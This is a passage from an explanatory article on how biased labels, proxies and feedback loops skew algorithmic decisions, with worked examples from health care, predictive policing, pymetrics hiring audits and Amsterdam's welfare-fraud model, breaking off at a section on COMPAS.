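| Need | 10 | 10 |
| Share of needed care received | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Predicted cost | 10 | 7 |
| Gets help at a cut-off of 8 | yes | no |

The hospital wouldn't offer the second patient any help until her need reached about 11.4 (8 ÷ 0.7). If two patients from these groups both score 8, the one with limited access is therefore much sicker. This happens even if the model has no data on which group each patient belongs to, since past bills already reflect who gets less care.

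The usual test for a trained model will not find this error. Developers set aside some of their records, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the outcomes in the records they set aside. This catches a model that has memorised its training cases without learning a pattern that applies to new ones. But in the records the hospital sets aside, the outcome is also cost. The second patient's recorded cost is 7, the model predicted 7, and her error is zero. Reporting the results separately for each group does not help, because the model predicts cost perfectly for both. A model that correctly put both patients' need at 10 would look worse, with an error of 3 for the second patient. The test also misses the bias in a model trained on biased hiring decisions, because the records set aside contain more decisions by the same managers.

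### The health care algorithm

The best-known example is the health care algorithm that Mullainathan found easier to test and fix than biased employers. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines its use at a large academic hospital. Health systems across the United States used the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, similar tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

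The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict total medical costs for the next. It did not use race. At this hospital, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. Doctors received information about those above the 55th percentile and decided whether to enrol them.

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 and linked them to medical records and insurance claims. This let them compare each score with the cost of the patient's care and with how sick the patient was. Outsiders can rarely do this because they usually see only an algorithm's decisions and have to guess how it made them.

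At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores. The researchers estimated that the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponded to a 30% difference in mortality.

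To see how this affected access to the program, they simulated what would happen if the marginal patients of both races were equally sick. They took a white patient just above the 97th percentile and a Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the next pair was equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

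That figure shows the size of the gap, but a real model probably could not achieve it, because the simulation used the number of conditions patients turned out to have, which nobody knows exactly in advance.

The algorithm predicted costs well, as it was designed to do. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost no racial bias. The small gap slightly disadvantaged Black patients, because they cost a little more than white patients with the same score.

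The difference arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer surgical stays and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage could not explain the lower cost. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and child care, and to the relationship between doctors and Black patients. In a separate trial that assigned Black patients to doctors at random, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

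The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. They trained all three in the same way, without race as an input, and varied only the label.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
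| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of the highest-risk group who were Black. As expected, the model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

Doctors could correct the scores, but their decisions made little difference. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures is small enough to be due to chance. If the program had instead picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

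After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the company that made the algorithm, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, they were working on a better version for a future release.

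Even for a program partly meant to save money, avoidable cost seems a better label than total cost. The most expensive patients might offer the greatest savings, but the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite suggests that these programs mainly prevent medical crises, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Using avoidable cost also selects more Black patients. A harder problem is that the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones who would benefit most from extra help. Hospitals assumed that they were, and the researchers judged the algorithm by the same assumption. If it is wrong, chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, although this would not justify using cost as a measure of need.

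Similar mismatches occur elsewhere. A clinic may want to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but its records of missed appointments also include patients who had no way to get there. Lenders have data on income but none on creditworthiness itself.

### Decisions that create the next round of data

Police find crimes where they patrol. If software sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime and then learns from what those patrols find, its own decisions shape its training data.

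*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of this in which one officer covers two areas. Each day, the chance that she goes to an area equals its share of all recorded incidents. If she finds a crime there, she adds one to that area's count. Nobody records anything in the other area that day.

Suppose crime is equally common in two areas, A and B, so that a police visit to either has a 10% chance of finding a crime. A starts with six recorded incidents and B with four, perhaps because police used to patrol A more.

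| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Expected visits over 100 days | 60 | 40 |
| Expected discoveries | 6 | 4 |
| Expected total afterwards | 12 | 8 |

After 100 days there is twice as much data, and on average 60% of the recorded crime is still in A. In any single run, chance moves the share up or down, but nothing pulls it towards the true 50%. The share eventually settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, which has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If each area starts with just one incident, every final split is equally likely. More data makes the error harder to undo, because once the records hold 1,000 incidents, another one changes the split by less than 0.1 percentage points.

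When crime rates differ, the model exaggerates the difference. If police find crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, B should get about 52% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead tends towards 100% in the very long run, but the drift is extremely slow when the rates are this close. If each area starts with ten incidents and both counts grow at their average rates, B's share reaches 90% only after more than 300 billion recorded incidents. The bias in the starting data therefore matters far more here than the drift.

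The drift can be much faster if the model discards old records, as real systems do. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the first area. Residents' reports of crime reduced this effect because they come in whether or not a patrol is nearby, but the model still settled on the wrong split.

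Their remedy is to discard more of the discoveries from heavily patrolled areas. Suppose the officer spends 90 of 100 days in A and 10 in B, and both have a 10% crime rate. She will find about nine crimes in A and one in B. If the software has a 10% chance of keeping each discovery from A and a 90% chance of keeping each one from B, it will keep an average of 0.9 from each area, which correctly indicates equal crime rates. In simulations, this filter brought the patrols close to the right split, including when the researchers applied it to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing program.

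The correction relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one area, they will find more crime per visit there, and reweighting the visits will not remove that bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may then fail. Similar loops can occur in lending and hiring, where a company learns how applicants perform only if it accepts them. This situation, called selective labels, also makes errors hard to measure.

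### Checks before deployment

The simplest check is to compare the training data with the people the system will judge. Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook advises organisations to compare each group's share of the two datasets and how each dataset defines the groups. If a vendor supplied the model, the buyer should ask for this information. Percentages alone can be misleading, because a model learns little from a group with few positive cases. If 5% of 10,000 records come from a minority and 2% of those are positive, the model has only ten positive examples from that group. If a system retrains on its own results, developers should also mark which records exist because of the model's earlier decisions.

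If people assigned the labels, developers can ask two or more of them to label the same cases independently. The raw rate of agreement is hard to interpret because some agreement happens by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two nurses each call 20% of patients urgent and agree on 90% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%, so kappa is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. A much lower figure for one group would suggest that its labels are less reliable. But a high figure does not show that the labels are correct. If every radiologist overlooks the same cause of knee pain, they will agree with one another and all be wrong.

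Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile", which combines three measurements that developers can make without a separate set of unbiased data:

- The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. In a set of skin images that is 86% lighter skin and 14% darker skin, it is 0.72.
- The separation difference measures how much better a model ranks positive cases above negative ones for the advantaged group. It averages two comparisons of AUC, one within each group and one that matches positive cases from one group with negative cases from the other. A high value is a warning of biased labels.
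- The proxy measure is the AUC of a model that guesses people's group from the other inputs.

When the researchers added one kind of bias at a time, the corresponding measurement rose and the other two stayed roughly level. The main exception was the data on criminal defendants, where biased labels barely affected the separation difference. Together, the three measurements also gave some indication of which remedy would work. The census data on marital status had strong proxies and signs of biased labels, and deleting the most revealing input greatly reduced the disparities. The employment data had little of either problem, and the same remedy changed almost nothing.

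The profile has no thresholds for deciding when a value is too high, so for now it is mainly useful for comparing datasets. It also cannot show whether a difference comes from bad data or from a real difference between groups. The experiments created biased labels by changing only some people's labels, which makes a group's outcomes harder to predict, but a biased label can still be easy to predict. In the example of the two patients, suppose the label is "costs at least 8" and the model predicts cost perfectly. Every positive case then ranks above every negative one in both groups, so the separation difference is zero.

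To catch that kind of error, someone has to specify what the model should predict and measure it separately. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend dividing people into bands by score and plotting each group's average on the independent measure in each band. If the lines differ by more than their margins of error, people with the same score have different needs, on average, depending on their group. The developers can also run a statistical test at the cut-off, where the difference affects who gets help.

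The independent measure will also have flaws. Doctors can diagnose chronic conditions only in patients they see, so a count of diagnoses may understate illness among people with poor access to care. The health care study may therefore have underestimated how much sicker Black patients were. Using several measures helps, especially if they are unlikely to share the same flaw, which is why the researchers also checked blood pressure and laboratory results.

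Sometimes developers have to collect the missing measurements themselves. One organisation that wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes is training its model only on people who have had a blood sugar test. Training on everybody, a common approach, would in effect have treated untested people as healthy. The organisation is using the model to score untested people and plans to send home testing kits to those with the highest predicted risk. According to Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook, early results disproportionately identified patients of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods.

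## How the same procedure produces unequal selection rates

A selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given decision, such as an invitation to interview. An employer can score every applicant with the same model, apply the same cut-off and still interview 60% of one group and 40% of another. Flawed training data can cause this gap, but so can accurate data if the groups differ on something the model uses. Selection rates are fairly easy to audit because the auditor needs to know only each person's group and the system's decision, not the right decision.

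### Why deleting race or sex does not equalise outcomes

Researchers use the term "fairness through unawareness" for keeping protected characteristics out of the inputs, for instance by leaving gender and ethnicity off résumés. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) considers this precaution generally insufficient, because proxies such as postcodes remain.

A rule can produce unequal selection rates without using group membership. Suppose a lender approves every applicant who earns at least 40,000, and that 60% of applicants in group A and 45% in group B earn that much. Group B's approval rate is then three-quarters of group A's. Deleting group membership from the lender's files would not change either rate, because the rule doesn't use it.

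A trained model can go further and in effect infer a person's group. If members of B did worse in the training records, for whatever reason, any combination of inputs that reveals membership of B will improve the predictions, and training will tend to find it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Barocas and Selbst, who call these "redundant encodings". A single input, such as a first name, is sometimes enough. Ceccon and colleagues point out that a combination, such as browsing history, can also reveal a person's gender.

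Many traits that each weakly predict a person's group can together predict it accurately. Suppose two groups are the same size and a file lists yes-or-no traits, each true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and unrelated to one another within each group. Guessing a person's group from one trait is right 60% of the time. Guessing group A if most of the traits are true, and group B otherwise, is right 73% of the time with nine traits and about 98% of the time with 99, even though no single trait would look suspicious.

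Two inputs can together identify a person's group even if neither is informative alone. Suppose half of each group lives north of a river and half of each group works nights. In group A, everyone north of the river works nights and everyone south of it works days. In group B, the reverse is true. Address or shift alone gives no information about the group, but the two together always identify it. An auditor who checks inputs one at a time will miss this. Training a second model to guess the group from all the inputs, as Ceccon and colleagues did, can catch it.

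Many of the proxies are relevant to the decision, so deleting them as well makes it less accurate. Income, for example, helps predict whether a borrower can repay. But avoiding systematic disadvantage to protected groups doesn't always seem to require less accurate decisions overall, although Barocas and Selbst conclude that it does. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost, it selected more Black patients and also found more illness. Accuracy conflicts with avoiding disadvantage only when the label measures the right thing and the groups differ on it.

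### The selection-rate test

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and also requires the gap to be statistically significant. The paper calls a disparity that meets both conditions adverse impact.

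Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two selection rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants. The auditor first works out the selection rate for both groups together,

*p̂* = (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂),

and then divides the gap between the groups by the typical size of a gap that arises by luck:

*z* = |*s*₁ − *s*₂| / √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, *z* would reach 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants from group A pass and 60 of 100 from group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.67. The combined rate is 0.5, the denominator is √(0.25 × 0.02), or about 0.071, and *z* is 0.2/0.071, or about 2.8. This job shows adverse impact against group A.

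Each condition rules out cases that the other would flag. If only 4 of 10 and 6 of 10 had passed, the ratio would still be 0.67, but *z* would be 0.9, and luck could easily explain the gap. With very large numbers, even a small gap can produce a high *z*. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) reports that in 2022 the models of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, recommended 56.1% of 197,821 men and 54.7% of 250,692 women. That gives a *z* of about 9, so luck is not a serious explanation, but the impact ratio is 0.975.

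*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that the four-fifths rule is not an appropriate test statistic and recommends significance tests such as chi-squared. (With two groups, the chi-squared statistic is *z*², or 8 in the first example, so this is the same test.) This is a good objection to using the ratio alone, but relying on significance alone would mean treating the gap of 1.4 percentage points between men and women as the same kind of finding as a gap of 20 points.

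The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a fraud check clears 99% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.97, but people in the second group are investigated four times as often. For decisions that harm the people selected, it makes sense to compare the rates of harm as well.

Moving the cut-off also changes the ratio. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, but group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

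| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below A's average | 84.1% | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| A's average | 50.0% | 40.1% | 0.80 |
| One standard deviation above | 15.9% | 10.6% | 0.67 |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.54 |

The scores are the same in each of these rows. A vendor could test its product at a lenient cut-off and pass, while an employer who used the same scores to pick a short list would fail.

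### Unequal rates and wrong decisions

An impact ratio of 0.67 can occur even when every decision is correct. If 60 of 100 applicants from one group can do the job and 40 of 100 from the other can, a test that passes exactly those people will produce that ratio. A ratio of 1 can also occur when many decisions are wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each group are qualified, and an employer selects the 50 qualified people from the first group but picks 50 at random from the second. The selection rates are identical, but about 25 qualified members of the second group lose out to unqualified ones.

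Unequal selection rates show how much a procedure's effects differ between groups, but not why they differ or whether anyone intended it. The difference may come from a proxy, a bad label, a cut-off stricter than the job requires, or a real difference in qualifications, which may itself have unfair origins. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* describes statistical evidence of a disparity as the first step in a legal assessment, followed by mitigation and defences.

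This makes the test a screening tool. It is easy enough to run on every model an organisation uses, and the auditor can use a bad result to decide where to look next, but only if they calculate the rates for the right set of decisions.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose two jobs each attract 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio | *z* |
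|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first job shows adverse impact against A and the second against B, but when the two jobs are pooled, the groups' selection rates are equal. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by Bommasani and his co-authors, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The warehouse recommendations don't help Black applicants who applied for finance jobs.

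Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose job 1 accepts 80% of applicants from both groups and job 2 accepts 20% from both. If 80 members of group A apply for job 1 and 20 for job 2, while group B applies in the opposite proportions, 68 members of A are accepted but only 32 of B. The ratio of B's pooled selection rate to A's is 0.47, although each job accepts both groups at the same rate. An auditor would need to ask why more of B's members apply for the more selective job, but changing either job's cut-off would not be the natural remedy.

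So the auditor should calculate the ratio for each job first. An organisation with many small jobs may also want to look at pooled figures, since a consistent difference between groups that is too small to detect in any one job can be detectable across all of them. But pooled figures are a poor substitute for separate ones, and until recently they were often all that outsiders could see of a commercial screening tool.

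### The pymetrics study

Bommasani and colleagues obtained real recommendations from pymetrics for December 2018 to December 2022. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, mostly large companies.

In the company's process, the employer chooses at least 50 current employees in a role to play short games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. A model learns to distinguish their play from that of random people in the company's database. The model then scores each applicant's play between 0 and 1, and the software recommends those who score above 0.5. It recommended 58.2% of applicants on average. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, since positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications and employers were unlikely to look at people the software had not recommended.

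Applicants never give the model their name, race or sex. Pymetrics also tries to remove bias from each model. In a study the company funded, external researchers found that seven models they inspected had been trained with constraints against adverse impact. Among commercial tools, this one looked like a good candidate to pass a selection-rate test.

It did pass when the researchers pooled all the positions. They then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

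| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

The last figure, 10.62% before rounding, is a share of the 772 positions with enough information, though press reports often describe it as a share of all the positions in the data. The share among the other 974 is unknown.

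The last column corrects for the number of tests. If someone tests hundreds of positions at the 5% level, some will look discriminatory by chance alone. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the tests by *p*-value, the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large. It then compares the *k*th smallest of *m* values with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. In a set of 100 tests, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest *p*-value and 0.005 for the tenth smallest. Every result up to the last *p*-value that meets its limit counts as significant. This should keep false alarms to about 5% of the findings on average, or roughly four of the 82 positions. Without the correction, 136 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

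Grouping positions by occupation failed to reveal the problem. Among computing and mathematical jobs, one in six of the tested positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants after the correction, yet the average impact ratio for those jobs was 0.81. Adverse impact by sex was much less common, with 17 positions showing it against women and one against men.

Two other percentages from the study are easy to confuse. Of the applications Black applicants submitted, 25.87% (39,986) went to positions with adverse impact against them. Of the Black applicants, 30.70% applied to at least one such position. The second figure is higher because some people applied to several positions and were counted if any one of them had adverse impact. Stanford HAI's summary misreports the first figure as "26% of Black applicants", and HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought* makes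 the same mistake. So does the headline of a Fortune article by Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, although the article itself reports the figure correctly.

Neither percentage measures how many people lost an opportunity because of the disparity, since many of those applicants passed and others would have failed anyway. To estimate that loss, the researchers calculated how many more recommendations Black applicants would have received if each affected position had passed them at the same rate as its most selected group. The result was 11,513, or 7.45% of all applications by Black applicants. For Asian applicants, who applied in much larger numbers, it was 29,320, or 3.75%.

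In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that the behaviour the games pick up may act as a proxy for race. In one game, players pop balloons, which is supposed to measure tolerance of risk, and a friend of hers remarked that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also suspects that the employees used as models of success were not very diverse. She stresses that the study has no causal evidence for either idea. The study also doesn't establish why the company's own precautions did not prevent the problem. The people on whom the company tested a model before release may have differed from those who later applied for that particular job.

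### How strong is the evidence?

The company's official audit, conducted by BABL AI, covered some of the same period and reached the opposite verdict, "PASS". Using 2022 data, it found selection rates of 50.7% for Black applicants and 55.4% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.915. The two sets of numbers are compatible because the audit pooled models from many employers, in line with New York City's guidance at the time, and Bommasani and colleagues got almost the same pooled ratio. An employer reading the audit would have learned very little about the model it was using.

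Missing data are a bigger worry. About 60% of applicants had no race recorded, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers think they undercounted the positions with adverse impact because they had to leave out so many. That is plausible for the total, but the ratio for any one position could be too high or too low if people who report their race perform differently in the games from people who don't.

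The count of 82 is also less exact than it looks. The researchers compared each group with whichever group did best at that position. That group did best partly by luck, so gaps will look a little more significant than they are. This probably helps explain why even white applicants, who had the highest pooled rate, had an average impact ratio of 0.962 across positions. The average for Black applicants was 0.839. The 1,746 positions also shared only 555 models, so one bad model may account for several of the 82. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why adverse impact was about 20 times as common against Black applicants as against white ones.

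The four-fifths rule is a US standard, and most of these applicants were probably not American. Only about 35% of those who gave a country named the United States, and the most common city was London. The results are therefore better read as measuring disparity than as counting possible violations of US law.

The study also has no data on how well applicants would have done the job, so Bommasani and colleagues can't say whether the rejected applicants were good candidates, or whether another screening method would have served employers equally well with less disparity. The statement in Stanford HAI's summary that these tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the data, which don't show whom the employers would have chosen without them. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, regardless of their scores, and see how they fare.

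The results also don't describe the current product. Harver, another hiring company, has owned pymetrics since August 2022, and the pooled figures in a later audit are different. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* reports that in 2024 Black applicants had the highest selection rate of any large group, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white applicants and 53.9% for Asian applicants. The document also describes any ratio between 0.9 and 1 as "no evidence of bias", which is wrong for pooled data, since the two jobs in the example above would score 1 when pooled.

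Harver does not seem to have answered the study publicly. It did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment, and Marketplace's reporters could not reach pymetrics either, according to *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. The company did give the researchers access that other vendors rarely allow, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings. The researchers acknowledge that other vendors may now be less willing to do the same.

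### Rejection by every employer

When many employers buy from one vendor, an applicant's results at different companies may not be independent. In the pymetrics data, different companies shared 42 models. If one of these models rejects an applicant at one company, it will also reject her at any other company that uses it, because it gives her the same score. Such repeat rejections were rare because few people applied to two companies that used the same model.

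Different models can also agree more often than one would expect. To measure this, Bommasani and colleagues counted how many people the software rejected for every position they had applied to, and compared the result with a baseline that treats the rejections as independent. For someone who applied to three positions, the baseline is the product of the three rejection rates, which is the chance that three different, randomly chosen applicants, one at each position, would all be rejected. The researchers then averaged this over everyone who made the same number of applications.

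The observed rate was higher than the baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. As a rough comparison, four independent rejections at the average rate of 41.8% would happen about 3% of the time (0.418⁴). Among those who applied to ten, 4% failed everywhere. Many news reports quote this figure, but it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. About 84% of applicants applied only once.

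Explaining the excess is harder. Even completely separate employers would tend to reject the same people if some applicants were weaker than others. Suppose four employers with no shared vendor make independent decisions, and each has a 20% chance of rejecting any applicant in one half of the pool and a 60% chance of rejecting any applicant in the other half. The average rejection rate is 40%, so the baseline for four rejections is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The true figure is the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.6⁴, which is 6.6%.

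Bommasani and colleagues' main evidence against this explanation is a comparison with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The baseline predicted the rate of universal rejection well in that experiment. But Kline and colleagues had designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so one source of repeated rejection, differences in applicant quality, was largely missing. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their own lack of data on quality affects this finding. Their evidence for a vendor effect is therefore only suggestive, and weaker than their evidence on adverse impact.

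A better reason to suspect the vendor is that applicants could play the games only once in 330 days, and the company reused the results for every application in that time. Lichtenberg writes that an applicant gets "the same score, twice". This is true only when employers share a model, but every model uses the same game results. If someone plays badly because she is tired or her connection is slow, that performance counts in her applications to every employer who uses pymetrics. With separate assessments, this would be a random error that a second application could make up for, but reusing one assessment makes it a systematic error that lasts almost a year.

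Because the models always return the same score for the same gameplay, the researchers could also test how applicants would have fared elsewhere. They sampled 1,000 applicants and asked pymetrics to run them through every model still available, which worked for 939 applicants and 495 models. No applicant was rejected by every model, and even the least successful was recommended by 52 of them, about 11%.

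Since applying for 495 jobs is unrealistic, the researchers also simulated smaller numbers of applications. For each applicant, they assembled a wider set of models that had each assessed at least one person in common with the models the applicant had actually faced. These sets averaged 145 models. The researchers then drew positions at random from each set. The chance of being rejected every time fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. Applicants whom a model recommends must still be considered by a human recruiter.

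The simulation reused each person's original play, so it cannot distinguish a lasting disadvantage from a single bad session. The company could test this by inviting a random sample of rejected applicants to play again and running both sets of results through the same models. If many passed the second time, a single bad session would explain many of the repeated rejections.

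## Comparing error rates between groups

Some auditors, unlike Bommasani and colleagues, know the right decision in each case, so they can count and compare each group's mistakes. To turn those counts into error rates, they have to choose a denominator, and that choice can determine which group appears worse off.

### Five measures of one welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen applications for welfare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an MIT Technology Review investigation, explains that the model was meant to replace caseworkers in deciding which applications to send to the city's investigators. It calculated a score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The city flagged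 anyone who scored above 0.56. Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, but a flag did not mean rejection.

The error rates come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them and sent back totals. For the first version of the model, the published percentages imply these numbers:

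| Out of every 100 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 22.6 | 39.3 |

Here are the selection rate and four measures of error:

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
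| Selection rate | flagged ÷ whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all who were not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all who were flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False negative rate | missed ÷ all who were worth investigating | 40.8% | 55.6% |

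For applicants whose paperwork is in order, the most important error rate is the false positive rate. Among these applicants, those who were not Dutch had a 44% chance of a pointless investigation, compared with 26% for those who were Dutch.

A flagged Dutch applicant could make the opposite complaint. About 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants, so the model was flagging Dutch people on weaker grounds. Investigators also care about this share of wrong flags, called the false discovery rate, because it measures how much of their work is wasted.

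The share of the whole group wrongly flagged measures the burden on a community. Amsterdam chose to equalise this share across groups because unjustified investigations do harm, and argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. But the share also depends on how many people in the group don't warrant investigation. If 90 of 100 people in a group warrant investigation and the model flags all 100, 10% of the group is wrongly flagged, although the false positive rate is 100%.

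False negatives matter most when the system offers something people want. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) gives the example of a school that offers tutoring to students it predicts will fail. A student who needs help and doesn't get it is a false negative. In Amsterdam, someone whose mistake the model missed avoided an investigation, but might later have had to repay benefits.

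### The labels behind the percentages

Base rates explain much of the difference between these measures. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of those not worth investigating. Applicants not worth investigating were therefore 17.68/43.88, or about 40%, of all non-Dutch applicants, so the base rate, the share worth investigating, was about 60%. The same calculation gives a base rate of 47% for Dutch applicants.

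These figures are not estimates of how many Amsterdam residents made mistakes or cheated. More than half of the model's training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. Caseworkers assigned these labels, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

Biased labels could reverse one of the comparisons. Suppose every label for Dutch applicants was right, but a fifth of the non-Dutch applicants labelled as worth investigating were wrongly labelled. Suppose also that these errors were equally common among flagged and unflagged people. Of the 35.4 correct flags per 100 non-Dutch applicants, about 7 would then be wrong. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would rise from 33% to 47%, above the Dutch rate, and their false positive rate, which was already higher than the Dutch rate, would rise from 44% to 47%.

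To calculate the false positive and false negative rates, the auditor also needs to know the truth about people the model did not flag, which is often harder to find out.

### Calibration

Calibration is a property of the score, before anyone applies a cut-off. A score is calibrated within groups if, among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the predicted outcome. Some definitions also require the share to match the score, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome. If that share differs between groups, a judge or caseworker who treats equal scores alike will treat people from different groups as equally risky when they are not.

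A calibrated score can still have different hit rates in two groups. Suppose a system flags everyone who scores above 0.5. In group A, it flags 100 people who score 0.6 and 100 who score 0.9. On average, 150 of these 200 flags are right, or 75%. In group B, it flags 180 people who score 0.6 and 20 who score 0.9, so on average 126 of the 200 flags are right, or 63%. A flag at a given score is equally likely to be right in both groups, but more of group A's flagged people score far above the cut-off.

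A very crude score can also be calibrated. If half of group A and a fifth of group B have the property, a model that gives every member of A a score of 0.5 and every member of B a score of 0.2 is calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.4, the system would flag everyone in A and nobody in B, so the false positive rate would be 100% for A and zero for B.

### The COMPAS dispute

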